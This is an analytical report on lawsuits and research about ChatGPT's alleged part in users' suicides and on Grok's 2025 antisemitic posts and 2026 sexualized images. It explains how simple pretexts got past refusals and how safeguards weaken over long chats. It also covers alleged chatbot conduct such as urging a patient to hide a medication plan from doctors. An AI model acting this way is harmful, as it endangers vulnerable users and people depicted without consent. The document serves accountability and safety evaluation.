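OpenAI stated its misuse defence in a sentence that many news outlets quoted. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the opening words, "To the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed to this tragic event". OpenAI goes on to say that Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" caused or contributed to the harm "in whole or in part". Defendants often list every defence they might later need, so the wording is weak evidence of what OpenAI will argue at a trial. The phrase "in part" also leaves open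 the possibility that the product contributed.

OpenAI based the defence on its terms of use. Storyboard18, citing TechCrunch, reported that OpenAI accused Adam of breaking its rule against bypassing safety measures. The company also cited a help page that tells users not to rely on ChatGPT's output without checking it. PC Gamer criticised OpenAI for arguing that Adam had broken its terms, which also prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

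The ban on bypassing safeguards applies to someone who invents a story to get an answer, while the ban on using the product for suicide could apply to anyone who asks in plain words about ending their own life. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibit using its services for the "promotion or facilitation" of suicide and self-harm. That version took effect on 29 October 2025, more than six months after Adam's death, so the wording that applied to him may have been different.

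"Misuse" in this sense is much broader than jailbreaking. If a company classified its chatbot's harmful replies by whether the user had broken its terms of use, it could attribute most of them to misuse even if no user had attempted a jailbreak.

Storyboard18 also reported that Adam's parents say in their lawsuit that he got round the safeguards, which makes them and OpenAI sound closer to agreement than they are. The parents do say in the complaint that he used a pretext, but they blame ChatGPT for suggesting it.

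### A hundred referrals out of how many

OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals has no denominator, but the complaint includes figures that could serve as one. It alleges that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm.

If there were exactly 100 referrals, each answering a different flagged message, about 27 percent of the 377 flagged messages received one. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI said "more than" 100, or lower, because some referrals may have answered messages that the system had not flagged. Some flags may have been false alarms. The system gave only 181 of the 377 messages a score above 50 percent, and only 23 above 90 percent.

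A higher share of referrals would not necessarily mean safer replies. The family describes replies that combined a referral with dangerous information, and a test that only checks for a hotline number would pass them. Common Sense Media's hotline figures for ChatGPT for Teens have the same limitation.

The complaint presents the flags as evidence that OpenAI was tracking the crisis as it happened, but they do not show that anyone at the company saw them. The family presumably had no access to OpenAI's internal logs when it sued, so its lawyers may have run Adam's saved messages through the company's moderation tool, which is available to developers. Flags produced that way would show what the tool could detect, but not whether it flagged the messages at the time.

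The family also cites OpenAI's statement that the tool detects self-harm content with up to 99.8 percent accuracy. Accuracy is a poor measure for rare events. OpenAI later estimated that 0.05 percent of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, so a tool that never flagged anything would be right about 99.95 percent of them. Recall, the share of self-harm content that the tool catches, would be more informative. The complaint alleges that the tool missed Adam's last photograph, which showed his preparations, and scored it 0 percent for self-harm risk.

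### When a pretext counts as a jailbreak

Adam's remark about a character fits the definition of a jailbreak if he made it to get past the refusal he had just received. But it took no skill, and ChatGPT had allegedly mentioned the idea first. Similarly, few people would say that a boy had outwitted a shop if the assistant refused to sell him beer, said it would be different if the beer were for a film prop, and then sold it to him when he falsely said that it was.

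Adam's history with ChatGPT also gave reason to doubt the pretext. He had already told it about his suicidal thoughts, and the complaint alleges that its memory feature had recorded his age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline". The same remark from a new user would be much harder to judge, since novelists do write about suicide.

Whether Adam broke the terms of use is a separate question from whether OpenAI should have expected him to. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* relies on a California test under which a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect "when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable manner". A rule against bypassing safeguards suggests that OpenAI expected some users to try. A one-line pretext is therefore hard to call unforeseeable, although a new and elaborate attack might be.

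OpenAI could respond that it foresaw the behaviour and took reasonable steps against it, such as training ChatGPT to refuse and to refer people for help. That seems a better argument than claiming the behaviour was unforeseeable, but its strength depends on how well the steps worked. The family alleges that OpenAI's written rules conflicted because they required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests, but also to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users to clarify what they meant. If so, the rules made pretexts more likely to succeed.

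The family says that ChatGPT flatly refuses to reproduce copyrighted books and lyrics, while its rules for suicide required only extra care. The comparison shows that OpenAI could build a firm refusal, but ending the conversation would not necessarily have been safer. A person in distress may need to keep talking to someone, and students and bereaved relatives have good reasons to ask about suicide. However, a chatbot can refuse to discuss methods and still keep talking about how the person feels.

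### The 2025 test with teenage personas

In August 2025, about three weeks before the Raines sued, the Center for Countering Digital Hate published a report on its tests of similar behaviour. Researchers posing as 13-year-olds asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, then repeated their questions on a large scale. They judged 53 percent of 1,200 replies harmful. ChatGPT volunteered further information nearly half the time.

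When ChatGPT refused, the researchers could often get around the refusal by saying that the information was for a presentation or a friend. Coverage by PBS and Education Week did not say how often they needed to do this, so readers cannot tell how many of the harmful replies followed a pretext. The group's later test, published in November 2026, did report separate rates with and without simple bypasses.

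A pretext may explain why the chatbot answered a question, but not why it then offered further information. A likelier cause of those offers seems to be that OpenAI trained the chatbot to be helpful. The Raines make a similar complaint, that ChatGPT kept offering to continue.

The 53 percent comes from a test whose topics the researchers chose because they were dangerous, so it does not show how often real 13-year-olds receive such replies. Many of the 1,200 replies answered the same questions, so they were not independent, and a different set of questions could have produced a noticeably different percentage.

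OpenAI did not directly dispute the findings. It said it was still working on how ChatGPT recognises and responds to sensitive situations, and that some conversations start harmlessly before moving to more sensitive topics.

### Drift over long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post called "Helping people when they need it most", according to *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Watwe, 2025). In it, the company acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its training should have prevented.

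This is drift, and a long series of sympathetic, permissive answers probably makes another more likely. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* alleges that Adam was averaging 3.7 hours a day with ChatGPT by March 2025, and that he and the chatbot eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. If so, he was using the product in the way OpenAI says most strains its safeguards.

The post only somewhat weakens the claim that such use was unforeseeable, because OpenAI published it four months after Adam's death and did not say when it had discovered the problem. The complaint also cites two test scores. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100 percent for handling requests for self-harm instructions in single prompts, but 73.5 percent in conversations with several turns. The lower score comes from a document that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025, so it does not prove that the company knew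 of the weakness while Adam was using the product. The longer conversations may also have been harder in other ways, in which case length explains only part of the drop.

Drift can make a single-prompt test very misleading. Write f₁ for the failure rate of the first reply in a conversation, f₂ for the second, and so on. If each f is the chance of a failure given that none has occurred yet, then over n replies:

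chance of at least one harmful reply = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)

A single-prompt test measures only f₁. The table compares two invented chatbots that both fail 0.1 percent of the time on the first reply. One keeps that rate throughout, while the other's rises by 0.1 percentage points with each reply, to 5 percent by the fiftieth.

| Replies in the conversation | Chance of a harmful reply, constant safeguards | Chance of a harmful reply, weakening safeguards |
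|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 73% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 99.5% |

The two chatbots would get the same score on a single-prompt test. A per-reply rate measured on real traffic could also hide the difference if most conversations are short, because the few long ones would make up only a small share of replies.

### Harm that no single reply contains

The formula still depends on at least one reply being bad enough to fail by itself. Some of the harm alleged in the Raine case built up through replies that a careful grader might have passed. In late 2024, for example, Adam asked why he felt no happiness. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and gently asked whether he wanted to explore his feelings. The family objects that it did not suggest a mental health professional. A grader who saw only that exchange could reasonably find it kind and accurate. But after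 months of similar exchanges, Adam was allegedly treating the chatbot as the only one he could tell about his suicide attempts.

If every reply passes, every f in the formula is zero, and so is the measured rate of harm. To find this kind of failure, platforms must judge the whole conversation, or several conversations with the same person, and calculate the rate per conversation or per user.

Warning signs can also be visible only across many messages. The complaint alleges that the number of Adam's messages flagged for self-harm rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. A system that tracked each user's weekly total of flagged messages could have detected this increase without classifying individual messages more accurately.

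Judging whole conversations takes longer, so reviewers can examine fewer cases. They may also see warnings more clearly when they know that the user died, so a fair test would mix such conversations with similar ones that ended safely, without telling reviewers which were which. Tracking users over time also requires a company to keep and analyse very private information.

In October 2025, alongside its estimates of users in crisis, OpenAI reported progress on long conversations, saying that its latest GPT-5 model had remained over 95 percent reliable in ones chosen for their difficulty. The meaning of this figure depends on whether OpenAI counted conversations or replies. If it counted conversations, fewer than one in 20 of the difficult ones failed. If it counted replies, and failures were independent, a 95 percent rate would leave about 8 percent of 50-reply conversations without a failure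 (0.95^50 ≈ 0.08).

OpenAI's work of May 2026 dealt with risk that becomes clear only over time. Some of its tests spread the warning signs over several conversations, which is closer to what the Raines describe than a single long chat. In the May tests of long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe replies improved by half. Those tests must have used different conversations or standards from the October test, because a system that was already 95 percent reliable could not have improved that much. The 95 percent figure should therefore not be read as a general success rate for long conversations.

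### Similar lawsuits

The Raines have since amended their complaint, and many other families have sued. In November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven suits on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reported the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative.

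Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco had 33 coordinated lawsuits before him by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service, which would protect the company from strict product liability. The families also allege negligence, so foreseeability could still matter even if OpenAI wins that argument. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the developer responsible.

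Some newer cases involve no alleged trick. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports the claim that ChatGPT led him "unprompted" into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. The Focal reports that the conversations changed after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, and that he later asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself. The chatbot allegedly neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services.

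Another suit concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a plan for her to stop taking her medication and urged her to keep the plan from her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that they also make the Raines' comparison with copyright. OpenAI's spokesman called the case heartbreaking and said the company had since discontinued the model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer app the day after she died. Pointing to that removal would not help OpenAI in the Habib case, because Mathias allegedly began expressing suicidal thoughts in late March, after the removal and months after OpenAI's October claim about long conversations. However, a single case cannot refute a success rate, especially a rate measured in a test.

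OpenAI has relied more directly on foreseeability in lawsuits over shootings. It told a federal court in Florida that it could not have known what the man accused of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University was planning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The plaintiff, a victim's widow, says ChatGPT "failed to connect the dots", according to Hindustan Times. Like the Raines, she argues that the danger was visible across the messages even if no single message revealed it.

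The lawsuits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, involve different facts. OpenAI's systems had flagged the alleged shooter's account eight months before the shooting, and the company deactivated it. She then opened a second account, which OpenAI says it did not discover until after the shooting. Opening a new account after a ban is deliberate evasion but not a jailbreak, which uses a prompt designed to overcome a refusal. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reported that 30 new complaints had joined seven earlier ones, and that OpenAI wanted the original seven heard in British Columbia instead. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reported that in November OpenAI also argued that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about violent threats.

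On 13 April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg let a suit proceed on behalf of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI had objected to facing a separate state case over the mother's death. Seeborg found the two cases different enough to continue side by side. He did not decide whether Soelberg had misused ChatGPT or whether OpenAI could have foreseen the deaths.

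Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each in their own state's courts. They allege that the company promoted ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the states share counsel and that their complaints contain large identical passages. The eight filings therefore provide much less independent evidence about ChatGPT's behaviour than eight separately prepared complaints would.

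## Grok's antisemitic posts of 2025 and sexualized images of 2026

Companies were blaming users for offensive chatbots well before ChatGPT. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day because it started posting racist messages. Microsoft said a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability. Peter Lee, who wrote the company's apology, did not explain how the attack worked, but PCWorld reported a common belief that users had asked Tay to "repeat after me" and it had then added the phrases to its vocabulary. If so, the attack used a feature open to everyone and needed no skill. Lee wrote that Microsoft took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time".

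### Two explanations for the posts of July 2025

By 2025 Twitter had become X and belonged to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also makes the chatbot Grok. Grok has an account on X and replies publicly when users mention it in a post.

On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and repeatedly used a known antisemitic meme in replies to posts about people with Jewish surnames. The next day Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated", according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender*. He put much of the blame on users but also admitted a weakness in the product.

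Late on 11 July, xAI gave a different explanation. It said that an update to code "upstream" of the chatbot had added outdated instructions to those Grok received, and had been active for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduced the instructions xAI blamed. One was "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was to understand a post's tone, context and language and "reflect that in your response", and a third was to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging".

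The two explanations are partly compatible. A chatbot instructed to reflect the tone of a post is easy to lead, so "too compliant" may fairly describe the effect of the added lines. xAI said the lines had made Grok reinforce hate speech already in a thread and go along with "unsavory" requests it should have refused. Some users were presumably trying to get such replies.

But Musk's word "manipulated" implies that someone was trying to influence Grok. On xAI's explanation, Grok could pick up an extremist tone from a thread in which nobody was trying to do so. Engadget also reported that some of the replies with Nazi references came without any prompting of that kind, and Musk's explanation does not cover those. xAI's explanation is better because the instructions account for both kinds of reply. It places the cause in the system prompt, which only the operator can change.

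xAI's method also suits the question. It said it had found the lines through "ablations", experiments in which engineers remove one part of a system at a time and check whether the fault goes away. Suppose Grok wrote hateful replies to 50 of 1,000 posts with the added lines and to 2 of the same 1,000 without them (both numbers are invented). The users' posts would be identical in both runs, so the lines would have made the difference in 48 cases. xAI named the lines but gave no failure rates with and without them, so outsiders have to take its word for how much they mattered.

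The 16-hour update may have made an existing tendency much worse without creating it. xAI dated the update to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, but Axios reported that Grok had already repeated an antisemitic trope about Jewish people in Hollywood on 5 July. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick, a senior fellow at the American Immigration Council, said that Grok had used the meme about surnames hundreds of times and that this was not new. He blamed instructions that Musk had "put in a few days ago". Musk had promoted an update a few days before the episode, saying that it would significantly improve Grok's answers.

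xAI also said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). This is true in the sense that xAI had not retrained the model. But instructions have an effect only through a model, and a different model might have followed the same three lines by being rude about politicians. Axios argued in a comment that Grok was reflecting X's own atmosphere, because Musk had trained it on X's content. Testing that idea would require giving the same instructions to several models, and Axios did not report any such test.

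A second failure, in a new version called Grok 4, happened without an offensive thread. Users who asked Grok 4 for its surname could get "MechaHitler" as the answer, according to a company statement that Willison (2025), a software developer, quoted on 15 July. Grok 4 had no surname, so it searched the internet and found the joke about its own earlier posts. The request was ordinary, and neither the removed lines nor a manipulative user can explain the reply. xAI changed Grok's instructions again.

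The rewritten instructions covered both of the original explanations. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that they told Grok to avoid engaging directly with users who seemed to be manipulating or provoking it, but still encouraged politically incorrect claims if Grok could support them with evidence.

No company or outside group seems to have published a rate for the July posts. X deleted a number of them, which made counting harder. TheWrap's *Elon Musk Blames X's Antisemitic AI Meltdown on Grok* reported that X also said it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts". This suggests that any filter on Grok's replies had been weak or missing until then.

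### What Musk denied in January 2026

On 29 December 2025, X began letting users edit pictures on the site with Grok. Interest grew quickly two days later, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Users began replying to photographs of women, and sometimes of children, asking Grok to undress them, and Grok posted the results publicly.

X's first official answer addressed the users. On 3 January it warned that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) pointed out that the statement contained no apology for how Grok worked. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

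Musk gave a fuller answer on 14 January, quoted in Tom's Guide's *I'm not aware of it*. He wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero." He added that Grok makes images only when users ask and refuses to produce anything illegal. He said that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" may sometimes do something unexpected, and that the company then fixes the bug at once.

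His denial was narrow. He said he did not know of any naked images of children, which does not rule out that they existed and does not cover images of children in bikinis or underwear. He also did not deny that Grok had undressed adults, the subject of most complaints. His statement about illegal images was broader, but it described Grok's "operating principle", meaning what Grok is supposed to do. He mentioned adversarial hacking as something that may happen, without claiming that it had produced the images in the complaints.

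Some evidence casts doubt even on Musk's narrow denial. Indicator reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse imagery, said people had used Grok's standalone app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. Sexual images need not show nudity, so the report does not strictly contradict Musk, but it makes it hard to believe that the true figure was zero.

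### What users typed

Grok's editing feature produced sexualized images from very short prompts. An AFP report carried by SpaceDaily gave "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes" as examples that worked. Federica Fedorczyk, who studies AI and criminal justice at Oxford, also attributed the images to "simple user requests" (*Chatbot-driven sexual abuse*). Grok even accepted an undisguised request to put a Holocaust survivor in a bikini with a swastika on it, according to Indicator.

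Jailbreaks also played some part. A researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected a sample of about 500 posts, which contained some engineered prompts as well as plain ones. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* reports that on 9 January analysts took only 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were using to make child sexual abuse material with Grok.

None of this evidence gives the share of images that came from each kind of prompt. A random sample of 500 posts would estimate any such share to within about 4 percentage points. But searching for posts with obvious words will tend to miss engineered prompts, because their writers may have avoided those words, so the share of jailbreaks could be higher than a collection of visible posts suggests.

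Even so, jailbreaks are unlikely to explain most of the images, because users had little reason to engineer a prompt when five plain words were enough. They had more reason to do so for material that Grok was more likely to refuse, so jailbreaks may well account for a larger share of the worst images than of all images.

Most of these prompts were openly harmful requests, but the harm depended on whether the person in the photograph had agreed. The same words are harmless when people ask for pictures of themselves, as the feature's first users did, according to Tom's Guide, and as Musk's own picture suggests. Grok could not determine consent from the picture, but it could often detect that the user was replying to somebody else's post.

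It is also unclear whether X's rules prohibited all of these edits at the time. X says it has zero tolerance for non-consensual nudity, but a bikini is not nudity, and X announced a specific block on editing real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis" only on 14 January. Like the romantic conversations that Meta's written standards allowed, many of the images may have complied with the operator's rules when Grok made them, even though they were harmful by any outside standard that considers consent.

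"User-caused" and "default behaviour" both describe what happened. Musk was right that Grok made nothing until somebody asked, and people who asked it to undress a stranger are responsible for asking. But they asked in plain words, and Grok as shipped complied without anyone having to trick a safeguard.

The number of images also changed with X's decisions. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* investigation, reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many. The feature was already available for the last two days of the first period, so its launch alone does not explain the timing. Musk's picture showed millions of people what it could do. The number fell sharply when X limited image creation to paying users on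 8 January, with no sign that users had become better behaved.

### Counting from public posts

Snap, Meta and OpenAI calculated their rates from private conversations that outsiders could not examine. Because Grok posted its images in public, researchers could collect real output and calculate what share was sexualized, instead of writing risky prompts as outside testers of other chatbots did. The result is close to a traffic rate, with images posted on X as the denominator.

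*Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, was one of the earliest counts and covered over 20,000 images and 50,000 user requests. AI Forensics found people in "minimal attire" in 53 percent of the images, and 81 percent of those people appeared to be women. Using Google's Gemini model, it classified 2 percent of the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger. The requests dated from 25 December to 1 January, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026), so most of the sample came from before the peak.

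Genevieve Oh, an independent deepfake researcher, counted Grok's output over 24 hours in early January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). TechSpot reported her estimate that 85 percent of Grok's images were sexualized. If both figures describe the same day, Grok posted about 7,900 images an hour in her data, or 190,000 a day, compared with about 490,000 a day based on the *Times* total. Oh may have measured a quieter day, or she may have captured only part of the output. If she captured only part, her hourly count is too low and her percentage depends on which part she captured.

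The two largest studies appeared on 22 January. For *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. It classified 12,995 as sexualized and 101 as sexualized and likely to show children, according to the table reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The *Times* analysed 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, using one AI model to identify pictures containing women and another to identify sexual ones. People checked a selection of the results.

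| Count | Period | Counted as | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying | 85% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualized images of women | at least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualized photorealistic images of anyone | 65% |

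All four shares are thousands of times higher than the 0.01 and 0.02 percent that Snap and Meta reported. Part of the difference comes from the denominator. Snap and Meta divided by every kind of reply, while these researchers divided only by images, so including Grok's text answers would lower its rate. But millions of sexualized images in under two weeks would not be a fringe problem under any plausible denominator.

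These shares also don't measure how often Grok complied with undressing requests, because they leave out the requests it refused, which produced no images. Calculating that rate would require counting refusals too. If Grok had refused half of all undressing requests, the share of sexualized images could still have been 65 percent.

### The margins of error

The Center scaled up its sample counts using an unrounded total of about 4.62 million images, so each sampled image represents about 231 on X. The 12,995 sexualized images in the sample became a published estimate of 3,002,712, and the 101 of children became 23,338.

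For a share p in a random sample of n images, the 95 percent margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With p at 0.65 and n at 20,000, the margin of error is about 0.0066, or 0.7 percentage points. If the Center's labels were right, the true share would therefore lie between about 64.3 and 65.6 percent. On an estimate of 3 million images, the margin is roughly 30,000 either way.

The estimate for children is proportionally much less precise because it depends on only 101 images. The same formula gives a margin of about 20 images, so the count could reasonably have been anything from 81 to 121, which scales up to between 19,000 and 28,000 images. Even the lower figure is very large, but a difference of a few thousand between two such estimates would not be evidence of a real change.

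The Center drew individual images from the whole set, so these margins of error don't need to be widened to account for users who asked for dozens of edits. They are valid only if the sample was random and the set of 4.6 million images was complete.

Writers who repeat such estimates often leave out the uncertainty. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. The Center's figure was the middle of a range, so "at least" would better fit the low end, 19,000. The Center also counted sexualized images of children, including children in swimwear, and not all of these images would meet a legal definition of abuse material.

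### Why one study found 41 percent and the other 65

The two main estimates differ by 24 percentage points. If the 525,000 images the *Times* analysed were a random sample, its margin of error would be about 0.13 points, and the Center's is 0.7. Chance cannot explain a gap that large, so the two studies must have counted different things or looked at different sets of images.

The clearest difference is that the *Times* counted only women, while the Center counted men, women and children. AI Forensics' data allow a rough estimate of the effect. If women made up 81 percent of the Center's sexualized images, as they did of AI Forensics' images of people in minimal attire, sexualized images of women would make up about 53 percent of the Center's whole sample, which removes half of the gap. AI Forensics' figures imply that about 43 percent of all the images it examined showed women in minimal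 attire (0.53 × 0.81), very close to the *Times* figure.

The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* credited the Center with an estimate of almost 2 million images of women. That would be about 43 percent of the total and close nearly all of the gap. But the Center's table has no line for women, and The Independent may have rounded up the *Times*'s 1.8 million.

The Center and the *Times* also used different standards for "sexualized". The Center included people in underwear, swimwear or other revealing clothing, people in sexual positions, and people covered in fluid meant to look sexual, so a woman standing on a beach in a bikini would count. The *Times* used a model to classify images as sexual in nature and called its estimate conservative, so it probably left out some of the milder pictures.

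The difference in dates explains very little of the gap between the estimates. The Center included two pre-surge days that the *Times* total left out, but those days added only about 200,000 images to 4.4 million. Even if all of them had been sexualized, they would have raised the overall share by at most about 3 points. Deleted posts could matter more, because X was removing posts throughout this period. A study that collected posts later would have missed more of the deleted ones, which were probably worse than average.

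The *Times* figure is the better estimate of how many images sexualized women, and the Center's is the better estimate of how many sexualized anyone, by a broad definition. Both support the more cautious claim that Grok posted well over a million sexualized images in less than two weeks.

### What the counts leave out

The Center used an AI tool to label the adult images. El Español's *Grok habría generado 3 millones de fotos sexualizadas de mujeres* (2026) reported the tool's "precisión" as 95 percent, which can mean either overall accuracy or precision. If it means that 5 percent of the labels were wrong, up to 1,000 of the 20,000 images were mislabeled. The true share would be 60 percent if all the mistakes were false alarms and 70 percent if all were misses. Labeling errors could shift the estimate about seven times as much as sampling error, although mistakes in both directions would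 partly cancel out.

A tool with that error rate could not reliably count the images of children on its own. They made up only 0.5 percent of the sample, so false alarms could easily have outnumbered them, as with the rare messages that OpenAI tried to count. The Center therefore had people check the flagged images and keep only those that clearly showed someone under 18. The tool may still have missed some, so the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. The manual check may also partly explain why AI Forensics' figure for young people was four times higher. That figure relied on Gemini's classifications alone, included 18-year-olds, and did not require the image to be sexualized.

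The Center also sensibly took steps to avoid viewing child sexual abuse material, so its sample cannot test Musk's claim of "literally zero". Even if a full check of 20,000 images had found no naked children, there could still be up to about 690 such images among the 4.6 million, by the 3/n rule.

The Center's data do not record consent. The Independent noted that the Center had not analysed the prompts or the original pictures, so it could not tell whether Grok had edited a photograph or invented one, whether the original was already sexualized, or whether the person had agreed. Some of the 3 million images must show users who asked for a bikini picture of themselves. All 3 million are often described as non-consensual, which goes beyond the evidence. The count also depends heavily on the standard used. Indicator reported that Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, conservatively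 estimated that Grok was posting about one non-consensual sexualized image a minute in the stream it observed on 31 December. The Center's average for sexualized images, whether or not they were consensual, was 190 a minute.

The counts also don't measure how many people were affected, because one woman might appear in 50 images and another in one. Nobody weighted the images by how many people saw them.

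All of these studies covered only what Grok posted on X. Its app and website let people make images privately, and Conger and colleagues reported that they still allowed sexual content after X had restricted the public account. People who want to hide what they are making have a reason to use the private versions, so the public images are weak evidence of the rate in private use or of how often private users relied on jailbreaks.

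Researchers could have measured the share of sexualized images that came from jailbreaks, because many of the prompts, like the images, were public. They could have drawn 1,000 of the images at random, found the post that each one answered, and separated plain requests from those worded to get around Grok's safeguards. The margin of sampling error would have been about 3 percentage points at most. Deleted posts would have left gaps, and two people might have disagreed about borderline prompts, but the results would have answered the question that X's warning and Musk's remark about hacking raised.

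Such work depends on access that X controls. Marsh, of AlgorithmWatch, writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked the organisation's research into sexual images on the site. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for restricting researchers' access to its data. X had also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over how it collected data from the site. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending when the Center published its count.

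### Restrictions and later tests

X restricted Grok in two steps. On 8 January it limited image creation on the public account to users who paid for certain features, which reduced the number of images but did not change what those users could generate. On 14 January it announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for paying users. It also said it would block the generation of such images in places where they are illegal. Storey noted in *Ofcom welcomes Grok changes but confirms investigation into Musk's AI will continue* that people might get round a block based on location.

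These measures changed how Grok responded to plain requests. X added a refusal that had been missing or ineffective, which is strong evidence that Grok's default behaviour had allowed most of the images. If jailbreaks had been the main problem, X would have had to make its existing refusals harder to defeat. The location blocks also support this conclusion, since they make sense only if Grok could otherwise produce the images on request.

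The new refusals worked only in part. Conger and colleagues found that the public account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. *Guardian* reporters gave the standalone app photographs of fully clothed women and asked for bikinis. Diciu reports in *Elon Musk's X still allows users to share sexual images* that the app made short videos of the women undressing provocatively. The reporters had not asked for the undressing, so their requests cannot have caused that part of the output. The reporters could also post the videos on X without any sign of moderation.

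Reuters journalists also obtained sexualized pictures from Grok after the announcements. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Grok complied in Reuters tests even when the tester said the person had not consented. This removes the best excuse for the earlier failures, that Grok had no information about consent.

Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 percent of the sexualized pictures of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Some remained available through direct links even after X had removed the posts.

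Complaints continued through 2026. In June, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated images still on Grok's platform. In September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still generating banned content, according to *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026). To learn whether the public account still fails as often as in January, researchers would have to repeat the January counts with the same definitions.

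### What regulators have found

Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok in January, and several other countries opened investigations. The two most detailed cases, in Britain and the European Union, concern X's duties as a platform, which include assessing and reducing the risk that people will use it for illegal content. Under such rules, a company cannot defend itself just by saying that users asked for the images, because it has to plan for misuse.

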